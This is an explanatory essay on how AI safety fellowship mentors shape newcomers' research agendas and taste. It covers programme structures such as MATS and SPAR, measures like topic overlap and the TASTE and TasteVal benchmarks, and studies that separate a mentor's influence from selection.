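# How mentors pass on research taste and choice of agenda in AI safety

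## Mentors, research agendas and short fellowships in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some try to work out what happens inside neural networks, some build safeguards meant to work even when a model tries to get around them, and others work on law and policy. Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship of a few months, during which an established researcher supervises their project.

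A newcomer who spends three months on a mentor's project might pick up not only skills but also the mentor's sense of which problems matter and what a convincing experiment looks like. They might also pick up the mentor's mistakes. Researchers who study science quantitatively have used large datasets to examine what doctoral students take from their mentors. AI safety fellowships are too new to have produced anything similar, so how far the doctoral research applies to them depends largely on how closely a fellowship resembles a PhD.

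A *mentor* is an established researcher who supervises a less experienced one, the *mentee*. Universities usually call a doctoral student's mentor a supervisor, and fellowship programmes call their mentees fellows or scholars. An *agenda* is a connected set of research questions and a belief about why answering them would help.

That last part of the definition separates agendas that otherwise look alike. MATS's *Summer 2026*, the page where this large fellowship programme presents its mentors, includes two agendas that both try to explain how neural networks behave but lead to different next experiments. The researcher Neel Nanda starts with the obstacles to being in a good position by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, then picks those he can study with today's models. He will use any method that works, including reading the reasoning a model writes out. The Alignment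 Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants a systematic and theoretically grounded account of how networks produce their behaviour.

### How a fellowship works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has run since late 2021. It groups its fellows into *streams*, each supervised by one mentor or a small team of mentors. Streams belong to broader tracks such as empirical research, theory, and policy and governance.

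The summer 2026 cohort was the programme's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, or roughly 18 for each place, according to MATS (2026). That source is an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data published outside its main website, so the applicant count is a little less trustworthy than the other two numbers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 429 people applied that winter and 63 became fellows. Each mentor then had about three fellows. The 2026 ratio is close to one to one, but fellows may still share mentors because some projects now have several.

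Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 first described their background, chose tracks and took a screening test that a large language model graded. Automated grading continued in the next stage, and the 600 or so applicants with the best combined scores went forward. Mentors became involved only after that, when applicants chose particular streams and each stream reviewed and ranked the people who had chosen it. In earlier cohorts, the streams had reviewed their own applicants from the beginning. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describe a final matching step that combines the mentors' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams and gives each successful applicant a single offer. Fellows and mentors therefore choose each other before any research starts, so a fellow who later shares the mentor's interests may already have had them before the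 fellowship.

Who chooses the project varies by stream, but even the loosest of the arrangements described here starts from what the mentor is already working on. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. In a stream on AI control, the study of safeguards against models that may be working against their operators, the mentor proposes several projects and fellows can pitch their own. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of trust in AI systems, discusses his current research and the fellow's interests, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The largest arrangement, which MATS calls the megastream, opens with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try out projects for about a week before stating their preferences.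 The person who pitched the project then becomes its primary mentor and has the main say over its milestones.

The research phase usually lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, although it was 10 weeks for MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and stalled work. Fellows submit a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

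According to *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026), a post for prospective applicants, fellows usually spend the early weeks reworking their initial project idea, learning how their mentor likes to work, and working out what good progress looks like on a problem with no set answer. Recognizing good progress is close to research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, and fellows presumably learn much of it from their mentor's reactions.

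About three-quarters of fellows then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows in one earlier cohort did so, and gave a share above 80% in its call for autumn 2026. The extension matters when estimating a mentor's influence because it is longer than the fellowship itself and, averaged over all fellows, makes up about 60% of their time in the programme. Admission depends partly on a double-blind review of the fellow's work and partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who hopes to stay has a practical reason, besides any intellectual one, to do work the mentor values.

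### Other programmes

Most of the other well-known programmes also last between three and five months. They differ more in how a fellow comes by a project.

At the AI company Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentor. The research questions have to fit the company's overall priorities. The fellowship lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Astra, a five-month fellowship at the Berkeley research centre Constellation, is similar. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* pairs fellows with mentors at the start. The host organisation pitches projects, and the mentor and fellow choose from these together.

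In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentors publish project descriptions before mentees apply. People can apply to as many projects as they like, and the mentors choose among the applicants. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. For the previous round, which had over 80 projects, SPAR (2025) expected to take more than 200 mentees. The most popular project in that round received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, and famous mentors and organisations tend to attract more applicants. SPAR is also remote and part-time. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or about 65 to 260 hours in total, compared with 480 for a full-time MATS fellow, so a finding about one programme may not hold for the other.

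LASR Labs, in London, puts its participants into teams of three or four with one supervisor, and each team writes a paper. Its 13-week programme for winter 2027 begins with a "week 0", when participants study and criticise a handful of proposed projects before saying which they prefer. No other programme described here sets aside a week just for judging projects, though the MATS megastream's trial week comes close. PIBBSS recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy, so its fellows already have research training, and often a supervisor, from another discipline. It settles both the mentor and the project proposal during interviews, according to its announcement of a cohort of about 20 in Cape Town, running for roughly three months from November 2026 (PIBBSS, 2026).

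The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the clearest exception to the practice of choosing from a list of projects offered by mentors. Fellows in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* choose their own topics. They spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, with advice from a supervisor.

### A fellowship beside a PhD

The most obvious difference between a PhD and a short fellowship is length. In the United States, computing researchers who finished a PhD in 2024 had typically spent between five and six years in the doctoral programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal science statistics agency. A MATS fellow spends three months if they leave after the main phase, or about 15 months if they take the longest extension.

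Week by week, though, a fellow may see more of the mentor than a doctoral student does. In a survey of PhD students by Nature Portfolio (2025), 48% of those in the United States reported less than an hour a week with their supervisor, while a MATS fellow should expect at least an hour. But an hour a week adds up to only 12 hours over a fellowship, compared with about 250 over a five-year PhD. Results from doctoral training will therefore overstate what a fellowship can do if what mentors pass on builds up slowly, through many small corrections, but may overstate it by much less if most of it is passed on when a newcomer first learns what a good question looks like.

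A US doctoral student is often paid through a research assistantship funded by the supervisor's grant, which limits the topic to what the grant is for. In a fellowship, the programme usually pays rather than the mentor. MATS pays $1,600 a week in its winter 2027 cohort and covers travel and housing. PIBBSS pays $3,000 a month and provides accommodation, while Anthropic offered $4,615 a week for one group of projects in its January 2027 cohort. Anthropic's fellows are the exception, since the same company supplies the money, the mentors and the research priorities.

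Doctoral students do not all choose their own topics either. In a dissertation based on interviews with students, Xia found that advisers in the natural sciences were more directly involved in the choice than advisers in the social sciences or humanities. Empirical AI safety work is probably closer to the natural sciences in this respect, because it often relies on shared code and expensive computing. But a doctoral student has years to move away from the first project, while a fellow in a twelve-week program has time for perhaps one change of direction.

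After a PhD, many scientists take a postdoctoral position, usually under someone new. Among new US doctorate recipients with firm plans, the share taking postdocs rose between 2023 and 2024 in most fields of science and engineering, including by 6 to 8 percentage points in computing, the physical sciences and biology, according to NCSES. Researchers who study mentorship can then compare which of the two mentors a scientist's later work resembles. MATS fellows more often go on to an extension with ongoing mentorship, and most then take a job in the field.

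### How researchers measure a mentor's influence

Large studies of mentorship usually start from an academic family tree, which links supervisors to their students. Many of the links come from thesis records, since a thesis often names the supervisor, and volunteers have added others on websites such as the Mathematics Genealogy Project and the Academic Family Tree. An analyst then matches the names to a publication database, and can see what each person worked on before, during and after training, how often others cited that work, and how many students they later trained.

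Academic family trees can merge two scientists with the same name into one, and they leave out the postdoc who may have taught the student more than the supervisor did. Trees that volunteers build also tend to favour people who stayed in science and became known. A more basic problem for AI safety is that a fellowship produces no thesis, so its mentors don't appear in thesis records. Anyone who wanted a family tree of the field would have to piece it together from programme lists and co-authored papers.

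Citation counts are a rough proxy for impact. They are related to a paper's value but also depend on the size of its field, the fame of its authors and its age. MATS's own figures show how much age can matter. In January 2026 the programme credited its fellows with more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations, and by late 2026 with over 215 publications and 17,000 citations. The average rose from about 49 citations per paper to about 79 in less than a year, and since new papers start from zero, most of that rise must have come from older papers being cited more. Careful studies therefore compare papers from the same field and year, and count citations over a fixed period after publication.

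Citation counts have two further distortions that are worse in AI safety than in most sciences. Some of the field's work appears as blog posts or informs a company's internal decisions, and it gathers few formal citations however useful it is. When a fellow's main paper has a well-known mentor as a coauthor, its citations partly reflect the size of the mentor's audience.

*Topic overlap* is the measure most directly relevant to agendas. It is the similarity in subject between a mentee's publications and the mentor's, usually judged from their text or from the subject codes that databases attach to papers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst sorts the papers of a mentor and two former mentees into three subjects: interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), control, and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do).

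| | Interpretability | Control | Evaluations | Similarity to mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Mentee A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Mentee B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

The last column is the cosine similarity. For mentee A, multiplying the two people's shares subject by subject and adding up the results gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.37. The length of each row is the square root of the sum of its squared shares, about 0.68 for the mentor and 0.65 for the mentee. Dividing 0.37 by both lengths gives 0.84. The scale runs from 0, for two people with no subject in common, to 1, for two people who divide their work in identical proportions. When an analyst works from text, a computer first turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, and much the same formula applies.

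The result depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the subjects. If a database files interpretability and evaluations under one heading, the mentor's shares become 0.7 and 0.3, mentee B's become 0.9 and 0.1, and their similarity jumps from 0.31 to 0.96, although nobody's research has changed. Joint papers also raise the similarity automatically, because they count towards both people's shares. A fellow whose only publication was written with the mentor will seem to follow the mentor closely, whatever they plan to do next, so a fair test has to leave out joint papers and wait for the fellow's later work. Even then, the measure covers only subjects, so Nanda's fellows and ARC's could score as very similar while holding quite different views about why anyone should look inside a neural network.

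## What research taste is and how well it can be measured

Topic overlap can show that a former mentee still works on the mentor's subjects, but not whether the mentee has the research taste to pick good questions within them. Researchers often talk about taste as a gift. If it is one, a mentor could do little more than recognise it.

Neel Nanda, who supervises an interpretability stream at MATS, thinks research taste is mostly learned. In 2025 he defined it as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. The best-known example is choosing a problem, but a researcher also has to decide whether an odd result deserves a closer look, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and when to give up on a line of work. Nanda also includes deciding which of many messy findings are worth writing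 up. He uses one term for all of these decisions because he thinks good judgment is fairly general, so getting better at one kind of decision helps with the others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste more narrowly, as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It measures only the last two, so it doesn't show whether people who are good at those are also good at picking problems. This matters a lot for fellowships, because a fellow designs many experiments in three months but may never choose a problem.

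### The parts of taste

Nanda divides research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks too neat. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how the systems work and what each method can and can't reveal, which a researcher can use to support or overrule an intuition. The strategic picture covers which questions matter, what others have already tried and, for safety research, what would make AGI go better. Conviction is the belief in a direction that keeps a researcher going through setbacks.

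Suppose a fellow finds a pattern of activity inside a model that seems to appear whenever the model is lying. They might sense by intuition that the result is suspiciously clean. Their conceptual framework would help them identify a specific worry, perhaps that the lies in the dataset are all longer than the true statements and the pattern only reflects length. They would use their strategic picture to judge whether a lie detector would still be useful if it worked only on lies that researchers had told the model to produce. Whether they try again after the first two checks fail depends on their conviction.

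Nanda is wary of conviction because, in his experience, newcomers usually feel sure of their ideas well before that confidence is justified. He finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to help.

Taste is fairly easy to separate from technical skill. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before leaving to help start Anthropic, divides good research into taste and technique in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He defines taste as the choice of problems and of ways to attack them. In chemistry, technique is handling vials and pipettes. In machine learning it is less visible, but training a model or running a job across many computers takes similar practised skill. Someone can be excellent at either and poor at the other.

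Knowledge of the literature overlaps with taste more, since Nanda's conceptual framework partly consists of it. But a person could summarise every paper on a method and still propose a dull extension of the latest one. Reading can also mislead new researchers. Nanda warns that they tend to assume everything in a published paper was done for a good reason, when even very good papers contain sloppy choices.

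Preference is the hardest to separate out. Enjoying proofs more than experiments is a preference, which no result could show to be mistaken, whereas expecting an experiment to be inconclusive is a prediction that the experiment may prove wrong. The claim that a problem is important usually mixes the two, because it depends partly on how the speaker expects AI to develop and partly on what they care about. Only the predictive part can be measured in any strict sense, because only it can be accurate or inaccurate.

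### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Research taste isn't a set of rules that a newcomer could read. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued that much of what skilled people know is *tacit*, meaning that they can use it but can't fully put it into words, just as most people can recognise a face but can't say how. He thought apprentices picked up parts of a craft by watching and imitating the master, including rules the master wasn't aware of following.

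In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser whose design was already in print. None of the laboratories he studied got one working from written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had never built one didn't help. Some of the knowledge passed between builders unnoticed. For example, people who copied a working laser kept one of its electrical leads short before anyone realised that the length mattered.

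Collins studied trained physicists copying a known device, a laser, so his result supports the general idea that some research skill is passed on only through personal contact, but it is weaker evidence about choosing problems. The physicists could check whether their laser fired, even if they had picked up useless habits along with useful ones, whereas someone choosing a problem has no such test. A mentee who absorbs a mentor's feeling that a line of research is a dead end will probably never work on it, and so never learn whether the feeling was right.

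### Learning taste from a mentor

Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network, which performs poorly at first and improves with examples. But examples of good and bad problem choice come slowly. It can take months to find out whether a project idea was good, whereas an experiment often gives an answer within hours or days.

Even after a project ends, it is hard to tell whether it was a good choice. A project can fail because the idea was bad, because a good idea was badly carried out, or through bad luck, and nobody sees what the rejected alternative would have produced. In AI safety, a project's value may also depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. A fellow on a 12-week project might run dozens of experiments and learn something from each, but gets at most one rough indication of whether the problem was well chosen, often only after leaving.

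A mentor offers a faster way to learn research taste, which Nanda explains using terms from machine learning. In *supervised learning*, the learner gets the right answer with each example, while in *reinforcement learning*, the learner must act first and wait for a reward. Doing research alone is like reinforcement learning with very rare rewards. A mentor who says "run experiment A, not B" provides a labelled example immediately.

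Nanda advises mentees to learn as much as possible from each of these labels. Before asking the mentor which experiment to run, the mentee predicts the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the mentor's answer is different, the mentee tries to find out which fact or rule of thumb made the difference. The mentee then restates the argument in their own words and asks what is missing, which Nanda counts among his most effective ways of learning from people.

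Olah suggests a simpler exercise in which the mentee lists problems that might be worth working on and the mentor rates each from 1 to 10. He presents this as a way around slow feedback, since the mentor's opinion is a quicker substitute for doing the whole project. A mentee can get feedback on 20 problems in one meeting, more than most people could get from a decade of finishing projects. If the two disagree, Olah says they can talk it over or the mentee can run the experiment.

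For technique, he instead recommends programming side by side with someone who is good at it, because this passes on a lot that is hard to communicate any other way. That is very close to what Collins saw with the lasers. Under Nanda's broad definition, pair programming should also pass on some taste, since many of the small decisions he counts as taste, about what to check next, come up while two people are looking at the same screen.

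Both give advice from experience, and neither compares people who did these exercises with people who didn't. Nanda also tells beginners to put off worrying about taste, and to start with a problem from a mentor or a small extension of an existing paper. That seems sensible for someone who can't yet run an experiment properly. But it means that someone else chooses the first problem many fellows work on, and the fellows don't see which projects the mentor turned down unless they ask.

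### Agreement and accuracy

Predicting a mentor's answers trains a mentee to agree with the mentor, which helps only to the extent that the mentor is right.

Imagine a mentor who rates a long list of problems, and suppose we somehow knew each problem's true value. The mentor's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true value, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A mentee practises until their own ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the mentor's. With everything on a standard scale, each of the mentee's ratings is then

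mentee's rating = 0.8 × mentor's rating + departure

where the departure is whatever the mentor's rating doesn't predict. If the mentee's departures have nothing to do with true value, only the first term helps, and the mentee's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with true value.

If the ratings and values follow bell curves, a mentor whose ratings correlate with the true values at 0.6 would pick the better of two randomly chosen problems about 70% of the time, and a mentee at 0.48 would do so about 66% of the time. That is a big improvement for a newcomer who would otherwise be guessing. But a mentee who practises until they agree perfectly with the mentor will stop improving at 0.6 and make all the same mistakes. If one mentor trains many people, they may all share those mistakes.

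The assumption that the mentee's departures are uncorrelated with true value matters a lot. The departures have a standard deviation of 0.6, so if their correlation with true value is just 0.2, the mentee's accuracy rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, from 0.48 to 0.60. The mentee is then as accurate as the mentor while disagreeing with them as much as before. Mathematically, a mentee who agrees with this mentor at 0.8 could have an accuracy anywhere from 0 to 0.96. How well someone predicts their mentor is therefore weak evidence of how good their taste is, unless you also know how their departures correlate with true value.

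A rating exercise tends to count every disagreement as the mentee's error. Olah suggests running the disputed experiment, which could reveal an error by the mentor, but this takes more work, so people probably usually skip it. Nanda's habit of asking for reasons takes less work and helps when the mentee can check them.

Olah's career shows what a mentee might lose by agreeing too readily with a mentor. He compares researchers to investors. Some back ideas that everyone already thinks are important, which gets useful work done slightly sooner. He mostly tries to "beat the market" by working on what the community undervalues. His big bet was that people could genuinely understand neural networks with enough effort, and he says most other people weren't making that bet. A mentor with conventional views might well have rated the idea 3 out of 10 if a young Olah had proposed it.

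### Testing taste against expert opinion

The 0.6 in that example is invented. Nobody has a record of the true value of safety research to compare ratings with, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement with experienced researchers instead. It tested whether AI models could judge research proposals, but its results about people are more interesting for mentorship.

The study began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals. After some filtering and additions by hand, there were 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people judged each set of three, first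 alone and then in two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

Baig and colleagues report that the researchers barely agreed when working alone. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. After discussion, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. It was 68% for those, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

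The benchmark uses only clear cases. It includes a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs. On these, Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they based the estimate on combined scores from different people.

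So the 77% is the agreement rate for pairs where someone saw a large difference, and 53% is closer to the rate for an ordinary pair. These figures don't show that safety researchers lack shared taste. One model wrote all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones, so they were probably closer in quality than the ideas a fellow might bring to a mentor. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their own area. They also had only about 10 minutes to read and discuss each proposal, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE*, whose estimate matches the schedule in the paper. A mentor who has spent years on a topic may judge problems within it far more reliably, which the study didn't test.

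Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
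| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Different expectations about facts are disagreements of taste in the strict sense, since evidence could eventually settle them, while different weights are closer to preference. Misreadings and gaps in someone's reading are neither, and they account for about a quarter of the disagreements. A mentor's score without an explanation doesn't show which of these produced it, so a mentee who copies a 2 out of 10 may be adopting an insight or repeating an error the mentor made by skimming a paragraph.

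The AI models did worse than the people. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest matched about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Every other model, including the later Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored within that range.

In a side experiment close to Nanda's idea of labelled examples, Baig and colleagues showed the models some of the researchers' earlier preferences before testing the models on new pairs. This helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. A human mentee could likewise notice that their mentor always favours a certain method and get much better at predicting the mentor's answers, without having any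 better idea of which experiments with that method are worth running.

### Testing taste against results

A test of research taste that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion needs an outcome to score against, and citations are the easiest to get. In *TastyBench*, an early research update from 2025, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors treat taste as the ability to tell from summaries which of two papers will collect citations faster. They found that leading models were quite bad at this, but they suspect that citations are a flawed stand-in for taste.

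Jaffe and Sherburn built a more direct test. They created eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and split the work between two roles. The *Researcher* decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but writes no experiment code. The *Coder*, always the same AI model, carries out each experiment and reports back. The Researcher can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end AI chip and 120 hours overall. The final score comes from data the Researcher never sees.

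Twenty-four human experts played the Researcher under the same limits and with the same Coder. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and none of them could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand reading about the relevant field. This design separates taste from coding skill and knowledge very well, because the coding was held constant and everyone had time to catch up on the literature. The remaining differences come mostly from how the Researcher chose experiments and interpreted their results.

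Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs. If the best expert on a task uses 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model uses 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, but even its low end favors the model. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

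TasteVal shows that at least one part of taste can be measured against real outcomes rather than an expert's opinion. But its tasks come with the problem already chosen, so it doesn't test problem choice, where mentees depend most on their mentor's judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and Nanda expects people to learn fastest under those conditions even without a mentor.

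AI models can beat experts at choosing experiments and still do little better than chance at predicting which proposals experts prefer. Judging proposals may be harder, since nobody gets to run anything before deciding. The labels may also reflect a lot besides a proposal's quality. That is probably at least part of the explanation, because the researchers rarely agreed with each other before any filtering.

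### What MATS has measured

MATS tried to test research taste in its applicants for summer 2026. Many of its empirical streams used an optional exercise, built around a "nanobot scenario", in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, one of MATS's unsigned analyses of its selection data, compares 393 applicants' results with the streams' later decisions about whom to rank.

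The test predicted those decisions weakly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
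|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI (the last row) scored as well on average as those in the top group, so a high score alone can't show whether the taste was the applicant's or a model's. Including these 24 people probably also lowers the AUC a little, because they scored high but streams mostly passed them over.

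The programme's main application score, which combines research skills, technical ability and soft skills, predicted ranking about equally well among the same applicants (AUC 0.624). Yet the two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). If both carry real information, their sum should predict ranking better than either alone, with an AUC of perhaps 0.68 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. That result would also support Olah's view that taste and technique are different things.

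A less flattering possibility is that some of the link between score and rank comes from mentors acting on the score. MATS suggests that streams looked past the high scores of applicants flagged for misusing AI, which implies that they could see the test results when they ranked people. Even a test that measured nothing would predict rankings to some extent if mentors believed in it. Under either explanation, being ranked shows that a mentor approved of an applicant, not that the applicant went on to choose good problems.

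Mentors also rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but not on taste. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* covers four earlier cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, and finds the single combination of the four ratings that accounts for the most variation between fellows. That combination accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the ratings were unrelated.

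MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression lifts every rating. Fellows who are good at one of these things may also tend to be good at the others, and a single mentor's ratings can't separate the two explanations. The four ratings do contain some distinct information, since a second blend captured another 21% to 23% in every cohort. Still, if MATS added a fifth rating for taste, it would probably reflect mostly the mentor's overall impression.

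The research plans that fellows write during the programme seem a better place to look for taste, because fellows have to explain in them what is worth doing and why. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for these plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. Even the highest, from 72 fellows, is only borderline statistically significant. The scores also had almost no relationship with later publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

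Some of that gap is to be expected, because the reviewers scored a document while the mentors could draw on months of work. The scoring rules also changed between cohorts, and MATS suggests that the newest version, which gives more weight to reducing risks from AI, may reward something that mentors' ratings don't capture. But a fellow who wanted to know whether their plan was good could have received quite different answers from the reviewers and their own mentor, with no track record for either to show which to trust.

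## Telling a mentor's influence from selection

Even a perfect measure of research taste would not show where a fellow's taste came from. Suppose a former fellow publishes independently two years after leaving a programme, on topics very similar to her mentor's. The mentor may have shaped her interests. Or the two may have chosen each other because their interests were already similar. Researchers call this *assortative matching*, the tendency of similar or similarly able mentors and mentees to choose each other. Both may also have responded to the same outside events, such as a funder's call for proposals or a new technique that much of the field tried that year.

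Topic overlap would be high in all three cases. The cases differ only in what the same fellow would have worked on under another mentor.

| Explanation | Prediction if the fellow had a different mentor |
|---|---|
| The mentor's influence | Her later work would move towards the new mentor's |
| Assortative matching | Her later work would still resemble the original mentor's |
| Shared funding and fashions | Her later work would resemble both mentors' about equally, along with much of the field's |

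More than one explanation can apply to the same researcher. Suppose, as an invented example, that her later work has a similarity of 0.70 to her own mentor's work, 0.60 to that of other mentors who would gladly have taken her, and 0.40 to that of a typical mentor in the field. Then about 0.40 reflects the shared field, 0.20 reflects selection, and at most 0.10 reflects her mentor's influence. Some or all of that 0.10 may also reflect selection, because she probably ranked her own mentor highest for being the closest match.

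Selection can fully explain an apparent effect of mentoring. Van Ours and Ridder's *Fast Track or Failure* found that economics graduate students at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if their supervisors had good research records. But those supervisors also attracted and selected better students, and the paper found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor made any difference beyond that. It studied completion rather than topics, but selection on topic should be at least as strong, since applicants can see a supervisor's topic much more easily than the supervisor's skill at getting people through a PhD.

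### Random assignment

Assigning mentors at random is the most reliable way to rule out selection. Mentors and mentees then cannot choose each other, and research fashions affect each mentor's mentees equally on average.

The US Military Academy at West Point randomly assigns cadets to tactical officers, Army officers who mentor them. Cadets later rank the Army's branches, such as engineering or aviation, in order of preference. In *The Effect of Same-Gender and Same-Race Role Models on Occupation Choice*, Kofoed and McGovney (2016) tested whether cadets were more likely to favour their officer's branch when the officer was of the same gender or race. Compared with women who had a male officer, women with a female officer were 4.6 percentage points more likely to rank their officer's branch first and 18.1 points more likely to rank it in their top three. Black cadets with a Black officer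 were 6.1 points more likely to pick the officer's branch, but there was no such result for Hispanic cadets.

The difference between 4.6 and 18.1 points suggests that an officer more often gets a branch onto a cadet's shortlist than to the top of it. If mentors in AI safety have the same kind of effect, a fellow might start taking a mentor's agenda seriously without adopting it.

These numbers measure how much more often women followed female officers than male ones, not how much cadets followed their officers in general. Random assignment also doesn't rule out other explanations for the difference. For years the Army barred women from some branches, including the infantry, so a woman assigned to an infantry officer couldn't have followed him. Kofoed and McGovney found that their results held up when they allowed for this. But female officers may also have come more often from branches that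 women already liked, in which case some women would have chosen their officer's branch by coincidence.

The West Point study is better evidence that an assigned mentor can affect a newcomer's broad direction than that mentors pass on research taste. Choosing an Army branch is a bit like choosing between interpretability and policy work, because both are choices from a short list early in a career, but it is much less like choosing a research question.

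An experiment in Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice* comes closer to swapping one mentor for another. They randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students assigned to an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents weren't entrepreneurs. This is some evidence that a fairly brief relationship can matter, and it suggests that mentors have the most effect on people who haven't already seen that kind of work up close. Many fellows arrive with some experience of AI safety, so mentors may influence them less.

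### The sudden loss of mentors

Universities almost never assign doctoral supervisors at random, so researchers look for events that take mentors away for reasons unrelated to their students. One of the best-studied is the Nazi government's expulsion of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors, which began with a law of April 1933. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) uses the expulsions to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938.

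The government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, or about 18%. The dismissed professors had produced almost half of the profession's recent output, weighting papers by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and the University of Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to their papers in top journals from 1925 to 1932, divided by eight years, and averaged the scores within each department. A department whose three professors scored 1, 2 and 3 would have an average of 2, which would fall to 1.5 if the government dismissed the best professor and rise to 2.5 if it dismissed the weakest. Dismissals lowered the average in some departments and raised it in others, so Waldinger could separate the effect of losing good professors from the effect of having fewer professors.

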